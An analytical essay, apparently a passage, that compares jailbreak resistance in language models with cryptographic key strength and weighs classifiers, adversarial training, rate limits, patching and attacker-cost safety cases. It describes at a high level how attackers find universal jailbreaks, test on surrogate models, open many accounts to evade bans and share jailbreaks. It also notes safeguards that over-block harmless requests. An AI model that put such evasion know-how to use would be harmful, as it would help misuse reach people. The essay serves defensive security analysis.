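The first is the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests because they lie close to dangerous ones, and that it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin blocks more requests from legitimate users. At the model's launch in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests to a weaker model in "less than 5% of sessions", according to company figures in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026). By August, Anthropic had cut the blocks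 on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A provider can make the threshold only so strict before the product stops being useful, as the prototype that refused 44% of traffic shows.

Defenders could also use larger classifiers. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and compared them at the same rate of false alarms. Larger ones generally caught more jailbreaks, as did those trained on more data or more varied examples. Scaling up in these ways dependably improves protection, but the researchers did not find that each small increase in size came close to doubling the attacker's work.

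Adding layers of defence looks most like lengthening a cryptographic key. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, the attack success rate was about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Suppose every further layer also cut the rate by a factor of four, independently of the others. The number of layers would then be a true security parameter, since ten more would cut the rate to about 5 in a billion while the provider's computing bill and false alarms grew only linearly.

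Layers of defense are hard to make independent, whereas the bits of a random key are independent by construction. Classifiers that learn from similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, and an attacker looks for prompts that get past all of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers made more similar predictions than a classifier and a probe did, so combining a classifier with a probe helped more than combining two classifiers. The defender thus needs a new kind of layer each time, and there may be only a handful of kinds.

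### More training and longer reasoning

A developer can also spend computation on the model itself. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to the training data with the correct answers, and repeats. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how this affects the attacker's costs. Their main experiments used models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on classification tasks such as recognising spam. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

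They then estimated how much computation A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate when the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the trend is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

A = c · D^s.

On the spam task, the slope s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of one half, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the attacker's work. With a cryptographic key, by contrast, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the defender's.

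The slope makes the defender's position look somewhat worse than it is, because the developer spends D once, while the attacker spends A on each input. In one case, training that used 0.001% of the computation of the model's original training was enough to cut the success rate of a given attack from 50% to under 10%. The curves also moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. But attackers with a universal jailbreak don't have to spend A again for each request. The models' resistance also carried over only to fairly similar attacks, and training did not reliably protect any of them against an attack of a quite different form.

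Defenders can also adjust how much text a reasoning model produces for itself before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied this amount for two OpenAI models without training them against the attacks. On tasks with unambiguous rules, the success rate of an attacker with fixed resources usually fell towards zero as reasoning grew longer. In one such task, an attacker who controlled part of the prompt tried to make the model answer an arithmetic problem with 42.

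Longer reasoning was less reliable against jailbreaks for harmful information. It helped against a fixed collection of known techniques, but a program that kept revising its prompts succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since a reworded question may no longer clearly violate the policy, and longer reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity.

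They also had 40 people attack one of the models at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, which adds one bit of security. The three levels in between averaged around 16, and with only 20 successes per level, these differences are mostly noise.

Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open reasoning models at reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, one model's resistance to instructions hidden in documents increased from about 35% to 75%. Higher limits brought no clear gain on plainly harmful requests, and one model refused about 70% of them at every limit.

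If users can read the reasoning, as they can with open models, more reasoning makes a model less safe. When Wu and colleagues counted any harmful material in the reasoning as a failure, resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning limit rose. Every extra token is another chance for harmful text to appear. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 per token, it adds up to about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

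Extra computation at answering time has a different limit against gradient-based attacks on images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that it helped mainly models that adversarial training had already made fairly robust, so it can strengthen an existing defence but does not replace one.

Longer reasoning is also an expensive way to slow attackers down, because the provider can't tell in advance which queries come from them. If one query in a million is an attack, the provider pays for longer reasoning on a million queries to obstruct one attack. Longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, so the provider may want to pay for it anyway.

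### Limits on tries

A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, about 13 bits, and a computer could try them all in far less than a second. The PIN protects a bank card because the cash machine blocks the card after three wrong guesses, which gives a thief a 0.03% chance of guessing it. A 128-bit key needs no such limit because it has too many possible values to search. If the provider can enforce them, limits on attempts could likewise protect a model whose jailbreaks are not very hard to find.

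The comparison overstates the provider's security in one respect. Each bank card has its own PIN, so a thief with 3,334 stolen cards has to start guessing again with each card and can expect to unlock one. But all accounts at an AI service lead to the same model, as if all the cards had the same PIN. Three new guesses on each card would then cover every possible PIN, and the correct one would unlock all the cards.

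For an attacker with many accounts, the cost per query is therefore

c + a/b,

where c is the provider's charge for a query, a is the price of a new account and b is the number of queries an account lasts. Halving b doubles the second term. The provider gains in proportion to its strictness, not exponentially, and stricter rules catch more innocent people.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, and a heavy user sends 2,000 of them. That user can expect one flag. If flags fell on users at random, a provider that banned people at the first flag would ban 63% of such users, while one that waited for the fifth would ban only 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues counted participants as seriously attacking the system only if more than 5% of their queries were refused, a hundred times the ordinary rate. An attacker flagged at 5% would reach the fifth flag after about 100 queries.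 In practice, false flags fall mostly on people such as biologists and security researchers, whose flag counts would look much like those of attackers.

A rate limit adds delay instead of expense. At 100 queries a day per account, 198,000 queries take more than five years on one account but about ten days on 200 accounts. The provider could do more by making accounts harder to get, for instance through identity checks, since this raises a without punishing anyone for a false alarm. Large services may currently know little about their users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the US government restricted two Claude models to US nationals in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone.

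Attackers can also do most of their searching on a surrogate, such as an open model on their own computer. There they can test prompts without risking an account, then send only the most promising ones to the real target. Even a modest transfer rate, like the 15% that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured, could then help an attacker find a working prompt before being banned. This works less well if the target has classifiers that the attacker can't copy, because a prompt that gets past the surrogate's refusals may still trigger those classifiers.

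### Sharing and patching

A universal jailbreak works for everyone who has it, whereas a stolen cipher key exposes only one person's messages. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on jailbroken Claude models. Safeguards that make jailbreaks take longer to find affect the customers of such a tool only through its price. But the provider can more easily notice a jailbreak that many people use, and then patch it.

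Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid patching as a complement to classifiers, and it is the closest thing a provider has to changing a cryptographic key. For example, after a jailbreak led to US restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned on July 1. The classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

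Changing a cipher key takes honest users almost no effort and makes everything an attacker learned about the old key useless. But patching a model blocks one jailbreak technique and perhaps similar ones, while attackers keep their software, their experience and any other jailbreaks they have found. Even the blocked technique may still work occasionally for someone who keeps trying it.

A patch slows the search for the next jailbreak more when fewer jailbreaks remain. Suppose a model has K universal jailbreaks that are all equally hard to find. After the provider patches one, the expected time to find another grows by a factor of K/(K − 1). The search takes 50% longer if K is 3, but only 0.1% longer if K is 1,000. Nobody knows K for any real model. Patches that block whole families of techniques should work better than this calculation implies, though they probably also block more harmless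 requests.

The speed of patching also matters. An attacker who needs a single recipe may get it within minutes of finding a jailbreak, in which case a patch a day later is too late. An attacker who needs months of help with a long project is much more exposed to patches and bans.

### Open weights

None of these limits applies to someone who has downloaded the weights, and each try takes only computing time. At one try a second, 198,000 tries take a little over two days on one machine. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with computation even against adversarially trained models, so an attacker who can search without limit can usually raise the success rate by using more computation.

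The developer also can't patch the copies. If others can copy an encrypted file, its key must be long enough to protect it for as long as it must stay secret, including against methods not yet invented. A developer who publishes weights also has to plan for future attacks, but has no key length to choose. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is the most promising protection for published weights because it doesn't depend on hiding anything the model has learned.

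Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve, because attackers can choose whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak. Safeguards on a closed model therefore mainly protect against misuse of capabilities that open models lack, and only until open models gain them.

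## Why cryptographic assumptions are trusted, and how jailbreak resistance compares

Nobody has proved that jailbreaks are hard to find or that ciphers are hard to break. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove ciphers secure. In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, each compatible with everything mathematicians could prove. In one, P ≠ NP, but hard problems are so rare that nobody can produce one on demand. In another, people can easily generate hard problems but never a hard problem together with its solution, so there are no one-way functions and no ciphers with short keys. In a third, Minicrypt, such ciphers exist, but public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, does not. Most cryptographers believe that public-key encryption is possible,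 which would rule out all three worlds. They have a good deal of evidence for this belief, much more than developers of language models have for the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find.

### What cryptographers have instead of a proof

The factoring problem is to find two large secret primes given their product. Anyone can check an answer with a single multiplication. Jailbreak researchers have no agreed problem of this kind. FAR.AI and Anthropic use different tests for a universal jailbreak, so a technique could pass one and fail the other. Checking whether a jailbreak worked also takes judgement, and automated judges often get it wrong.

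Cryptographers can also generate new hard problems whenever they want. Anyone who multiplies two random 1,536-bit primes has a factoring problem that nobody has seen before, and no published method for ordinary computers solves more than a tiny share of such problems. Proofs going back to Miklós Ajtai's work in 1996 show that, for some lattice problems, an efficient method for random cases would also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. A language model, by contrast, is a single case. Nobody can afford to train a thousand leading models to see what share of them resists attack, so when one model resists, testers can't easily tell whether its training method works reliably or they were unlucky.

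A designer can make a cipher harder to break by lengthening the key, but nobody has found a setting for classifiers that raises the attacker's work so steeply with so little burden on the defender. Reductions also make research on one problem useful for judging many systems. For example, NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, include the encryption method ML-KEM and the signature method ML-DSA. Both rely on closely related lattice problems, so a researcher who attacks those problems is testing both standards. No such proof connects the safeguards of different chat models, so a red team that fails to jailbreak Claude after a month of trying learns nothing certain about GPT's resistance.

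A reduction can still contain mistakes or prove less than users assume. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions, and eight of the constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims. In every case the failure was in what the designers had built on the hardness assumption, rather than in the assumption itself. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that AI models found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI encryption scheme.

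Some of the most trusted ciphers, including AES, have no such reduction. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that designers of this kind of cipher combine quick steps into a deliberately messy structure that is very hard to untangle. People trust AES because it has been a standard since 2001 and nobody has broken the full version, despite secret testing by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and extensive public research.

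Published records make such trust easier to judge, and factoring has some of the best. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit challenge number from the inventors of RSA, with an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, in eight months, with better methods and faster computers. Other teams reached 512 bits in 1999, 768 bits in 2009 and 829 bits in 2020. The work that the best published method needs to factor a large number n grows roughly as

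e^(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 3,072-bit number takes about 2^60 times as much work as an 829-bit one. The 2020 team used the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, or around 2^67 cycles, so a 3,072-bit number should take about 2^127. That is very close to NIST's rating of 128 bits for RSA-3072. Like the 1977 estimate, these figures hold only until someone finds a better method, but everyone can see how they are calculated and watch them change.

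Jailbreak resistance has a much shorter record, because people have been attacking widely used chat models only since late 2022. Companies also replace their leading models within months, whereas the team of 2020 worked on the same factoring problem as the volunteers of 1994. Many people who find jailbreaks keep their methods private, often for good reasons, so others can't build on them or check how much effort they took.

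Ciphers are also designed to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key, a principle the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs recommended in 1883. If a key is exposed, users can choose another, and earlier research on the cipher still applies. Publishing a chat model's weights and classifiers, by contrast, would help attackers a great deal. When the provider patches the model, it changes the system that was tested, so earlier tests no longer fully apply.

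### When the trust was misplaced

SIKE, a public-key scheme, relied on a problem about maps between elliptic curves that cryptographers had studied in this form since 2011. It reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum contest in July 2022. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that other researchers had not connected with the problem.

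SIKE had a precisely stated problem, random instances, a security parameter and eleven years of public study, but it still failed completely. One warning sign was that its public messages contained extra information about the secret map, which the attack exploited. The problem of finding such a map without that information is still unsolved. SIKE failed before NIST had made it a standard, which is when a contest is supposed to expose such flaws.

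In 2026, AI models began to find flaws of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST contest. The work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 in computing, and was supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

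Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the larger HAWK-512 fell from 128 bits of security to at most 108 and perhaps as few as 81. At the 2018 prices Rosulek gives, even 2^81 processor cycles would cost about $8 billion. The designers could have restored the original level by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that they withdrew it from the contest.

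The same model had less success against AES. It made the best attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But that attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and the model found no attack on the full cipher. Aumasson suggests that this failure may be the more significant result. On LEA, a lighter cipher, the model made a previously impractical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds run in less than an hour on a desktop computer. The remaining 11 rounds still protect users, which is why designers add more rounds than any known attack can break.

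In October, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known hardness assumption. It concerns problems like the one in the small ReLU network described earlier, where an attacker has to satisfy many conditions on three bits each. The hypothesis was that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of bits, n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from Anthropic, gives a method whose work grows more slowly, and OpenAI announced its own at about the same time. The discovery changes very little in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

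A result that Anthropic published on November 30 is closer to real systems. It describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use such lattices. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Doubling n from 256 to 512 therefore adds only about 27% to the bits of security, whereas it would double them if the running time grew as 2^n.

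CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, judges the attack currently far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. But the panel expects improvements and recommends combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Such combinations are already common on the web. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older method.

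Some cryptography already in use has also turned out to have weaknesses. On December 2, the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the affected systems or publish the methods, but they said the public faces no immediate threat and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both now plan to replace their vulnerable systems by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

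After these discoveries, human experts' long failure to break a scheme is weaker evidence that it is secure. Green points out that the HAWK attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no new mathematics, and adds that public-key cryptography relies on a handful of problems that too few people have studied. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of AI.

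On the other hand, a cipher that survives a serious attack by these models has passed a harder test than any before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from how well systems withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument seems right. Cryptography is ahead of jailbreak resistance by this standard too, because replacements were ready when the weaknesses appeared and most of the damaged schemes had many bits to spare. Small models had only about 8 or 9 bits in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

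### The record of machine-learning defences

Many proposed ciphers fail, so broken defences don't by themselves distinguish machine learning from cryptography. NIST's first post-quantum contest began with 69 accepted candidates, and researchers broke quite a few of them before NIST chose any. In machine learning, though, most new defences have failed soon after publication, and few have withstood attacks for long.

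In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences, just accepted at a leading conference, that were meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. They broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the newer defences they chose, even though most of the inventors had tried to test against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

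Defences for language models have fared no better. Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues blame such underestimates on tests that use weak attacks and ignore how much effort an attacker would be willing to spend.

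Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare jailbreak defense to an arms race in which developers patch one technique at a time and leave similar ones open. They report that one widely known technique kept working on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers build safety into models from the start instead of adding it afterwards.

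This record may understate the strength of the best current systems. Small academic teams built many of the broken defences, none of which faced anything like the thousands of hours of paid attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. But experts eventually found universal jailbreaks in two versions of those classifiers, and the production version has been under attack for far less time than AES. A new defence that nobody has broken yet is roughly comparable to a cipher in the first round of a contest.

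### What a failed attack proves

An attacker can break a system in many ways, so its work factor W is the cost of the cheapest one:

W = the smallest C(a) over all methods a,

where C(a) is the cost of method a. A successful attack by method a proves that W is at most C(a). An attacker who spends t on method a and fails has shown only that C(a) is more than t. Some other method may cost a hundredth as much. The failure therefore puts no lower limit on W. It does put an upper limit on the attacker's skill, because someone skilled enough to know the cheapest method would have used it.

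In Anthropic's work on AES, Claude found nothing in its first runs and concluded that there was nothing easy to find, since AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and keep going. After several more days and about a billion tokens of output, the same model found an improved attack on seven rounds of AES. The first failure was therefore due only to how hard the model had tried. Similarly, with HAWK, one AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

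Repeated failures to find an efficient attack can still be good evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an attack exists, and that any competent team would have a 20% chance of finding it if it does. After one team fails, the chance that it exists falls to 44%. After 20 teams fail independently, it falls to about 1%, because the chance that all 20 would miss an existing attack is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. But if all 20 teams rely on the same ideas, their failures provide little more evidence than one failure, and the chance stays near 44%. Mathematicians have tried many different approaches to factoring over several decades. Most red-teaming exercises last days or weeks, and the participants often start from the same published techniques.

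This calculation is hard in practice because people who fail rarely publish the details. CIRG urges AI companies to disclose which ciphers their models failed to break, which methods they used and how much effort went into each attempt. The same information would be useful for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute publishes how many hours its experts needed to succeed, but an outsider can't easily tell how many unsuccessful hours other teams have spent on the same model.

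### Security without reductions

Much ordinary security works well enough without reductions or hardness assumptions. The American testing company UL, for instance, rates a safe TL-30 if its testers can't open the door within 30 minutes of working time using a specified set of tools. Nobody proves that a faster method doesn't exist. The rating is still useful because an alarm can bring guards within 30 minutes, and a burglar who finds a faster method has to visit each safe in person.

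Software is even further from the cryptographic standard. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate that professional programs contain 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and any one of them might let an attacker in. People still bank and shop with such programs because finding an exploitable error takes work, companies repair the ones they learn about, and banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders of language models should likewise aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than try to make models perfectly robust.

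Making jailbreaks expensive is a sensible goal when attackers want money. A criminal who expects to earn $5,000 from a fraud won't knowingly spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, unless they can reuse it. It works less well against someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because their spending is limited by what they can afford, not by what they expect to earn.

How strong safeguards need to be also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and each has a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards, so about ten succeed. If each success leads to a $10,000 fraud, the total loss is $100,000 a year, which a large company could repay. If instead one success in 1,000 leads to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Reducing that to one death a year would require cutting the success rate by a factor of 10,000,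 to one in a million, which is about 13 more bits of security. To confirm that rate directly with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million realistic attempts with no successes, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attack tested.

Severe harm doesn't automatically rule out relying on measured work factors. Guards of nuclear material rely on barriers to delay intruders until armed help arrives, even though no reduction to a hard problem supports the barriers' strength. But they design the delay around a response they have rehearsed, and breaking through a barrier at one site doesn't open the barriers at others. A model provider is in a similar position when misuse takes months, but not when an attacker needs only one answer or can share a universal jailbreak.

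Engineers who can't tolerate failures usually pay for stronger evidence. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA has spent about $30 million a year to keep one 400,000-line program to 0.01 errors per 1,000 lines, or about four errors in total. Ordinary practice would leave 6,000 to 20,000. They conclude that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, are essential wherever a failure could be catastrophic.

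Nobody knows how to write the specification for a chat model, because no precise rule separates dangerous answers from useful ones. Requiring a proof for every severe harm would therefore rule out all general-purpose models, including those whose safeguards already stop most unskilled attackers. A more practical standard would require strong evidence only for the capabilities that could cause such harm. Developers could then protect those capabilities partly with components they can specify exactly, such as a cryptographic check of a user's credentials.

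## A safety argument built on attacker cost

A credential check can protect capabilities that a developer reserves for trusted users. For capabilities open to the public, the developer has to argue from measured attack costs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case based on attacker cost needs evidence about who the attackers are, what they can spend, and what a jailbreak costs them. It also needs evidence about how fast that cost is falling, how soon the provider notices and patches a jailbreak, and how much harm one jailbreak allows.

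These premises depend on each other. For an attacker who wants money, a jailbreak doesn't pay as long as

C > n · v,

where C is its cost, n is the number of times the attacker can use it before the provider patches it, and v is the profit from each use. Suppose it costs $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the two most resistant models it tested, and each fraud brings in $500. The attacker makes a profit from the 29th fraud, so at ten frauds a day the provider has less than three days to patch. If the cost halves within a year, so does the time available. The other two models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* each took less than $300 to jailbreak, and there a single fraud would cover the cost.

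This comparison does not help with people who want to cause harm for its own sake. A safety case has to estimate how many of them will give up before they succeed.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an estimate for a hypothetical company. The attackers it considers work alone, have little or no relevant experience and can spend less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The company must show separately that its model does not add much risk in other ways, such as by helping experts, organised criminals or governments, and this may be harder than the rest of the argument.

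The company has specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Red-teamers try to get answers in any order, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The company then plots requests answered against hours spent for each red-teamer. Constant bans would waste the red-teamers' time, so the company tells them when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the company adds that time to a red-teamer's hours for each of these bans. Red-teamers earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company.

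An uplift model converts these curves into expected harm per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting a time t succeeds. The company calculates R with its model available and again without it, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the case without the model uses the success curve for an unguarded model, evidently by mistake.)

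Safeguards affect only p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice also spends a time E(r) on evading them, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The attacker is as likely to succeed as before but takes longer, and the safeguards reduce harm to the extent that people give up first.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt some attack. With an unguarded model, each needs 60 working days and 300 requests to reach a 10% chance of success, and has no chance before that. Without AI, reaching the same chance takes 300 days. Twenty of the 100 would persist for 60 days, and that number falls by a factor of ten for every further 240 days. These numbers are invented, but the time a guarded model adds to each request can be estimated from real tests. Gray Swan measured a 1.4% success rate per attempt for chemical weapons on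 GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies about 71 tries per request, or 1.2 hours at one try a minute. If the provider also closes an account after every 50 tries and a new account takes two hours to get, each request takes about four hours.

| Situation | Days to reach a 10% chance | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2 | 0.2 | – |
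| Unguarded model | 60 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 hours of evasion per request | 105 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 hours per request, including bans | 210 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Universal jailbreak found in 200 hours | 85 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Universal jailbreak already public | 60 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Account bans achieve more than refusals in this example, but a universal jailbreak undoes most of the benefit of both. Experts needed seven hours to find one in the best system that Davies describes. The table's figure for a novice is 200 hours, nearly 30 times as long, but spending 200 hours once still takes far less time than spending four hours on each of 300 requests.

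Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false but argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. This seems hardest for the assumption that the number of attempts per year is fixed. News of an easy jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise, and doubling the number of attempts doubles the estimated harm. Clymer and colleagues also describe the model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The number of attempts and the damage from each success come from expert judgement, so if the experts underestimate the damage tenfold, the final estimate is ten times too low, however carefully the red team worked.

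### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak prove

A developer may have no curve to use, because the testers found nothing. Suppose they spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If they would find them at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none is

e^(−1000λ).

The chance of finding no universal jailbreaks is 5% when λ is about 0.003 per hour. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours.

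Attackers who together spend 10,000 hours at the same rate could then still find up to 30 on average. The true number may well be much smaller, but even someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely would now expect about ten finds and a 91% chance of at least one. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute's team broke every system it tested, which supports a pessimistic starting point.

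More generally, the upper bound on expected finds is about

3 × k × (attackers' hours) / (testers' hours),

where k is how fast attackers find jailbreaks compared with the testers. If attackers are three times as fast, the bound rises from 30 to 90. If they are novices who work at a tenth of the testers' speed, it falls to 3. Total hours can also mislead. If 100 people test for ten hours each, they will never find a jailbreak that takes one person 40 hours of continuous work, although a determined criminal might.

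Sharing matters more than skill. Suppose the 10,000 hours come from 1,000 attackers who each spend ten hours. For each length of testing, the table uses the highest rate that the testing does not rule out, with k = 1.

| Testing hours without a find | Attackers with a jailbreak if nobody shares | Chance that all 1,000 get one if finders share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | practically certain |
| 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
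| 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

If attackers don't share jailbreaks, ten times as many hours of testing without a successful jailbreak means a tenth as many successful attackers. If attackers publish their jailbreaks, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours hardly helps, because everyone can use a single one. Extra testing then reduces the risk substantially only once the expected number of jailbreaks found by attackers is below one.

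Attackers can also use AI to search for jailbreaks. If a software agent finds them at a tenth of a human tester's speed, one attacker running 1,000 copies for 100 hours gets the equivalent of 10,000 tester hours, as much as all 1,000 people in the table together. The provider can run the same agents without having to avoid bans, and if both sides increase their effort by the same factor, the bound doesn't change. But the provider does most of its testing before release, while attackers can use tools that appear later. If better tools double the search speed every six months, a clean test of 1,000 hours is equivalent to only 500 hours after six months, and the bound doubles to about 6 per 1,000 hours. A safety case based on such a test therefore needs an expiry date or continued testing after release.

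### How long a jailbreak stays usable

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company keeps testing its safeguards for as long as the model is available. Its red team watches social media and black markets for new techniques, and the company buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on known jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed a set threshold, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

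A simulation tested whether responding within a month is fast enough. In it, novices start their attempts at random times, and one day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The novices still need time to finish their projects, so with the example settings the risk took three months to pass the threshold, which leaves a margin of two months. For a harm that takes only a few days to carry out, a month would be far too slow.

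The effect of faster patching is easy to calculate if attackers find 30 universal jailbreaks a year at random times and share each one immediately. If a patch stops each jailbreak after d days, at least one works for a share

1 − e^(−30d/365)

of the year. This is about 8% if patches take a day, 44% if they take a week and 92% if they take a month. Even with daily patches, someone who needs only one answer can wait for the next jailbreak.

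Providers can't patch a jailbreak until they know about it, and the reporting system is still rudimentary. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. It finds that they listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Outsiders therefore have little basis for assuming that most companies will patch a jailbreak within a month, let alone a day.

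### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a leading model went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement about how much harm one jailbreak allows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Participants in a bug-bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

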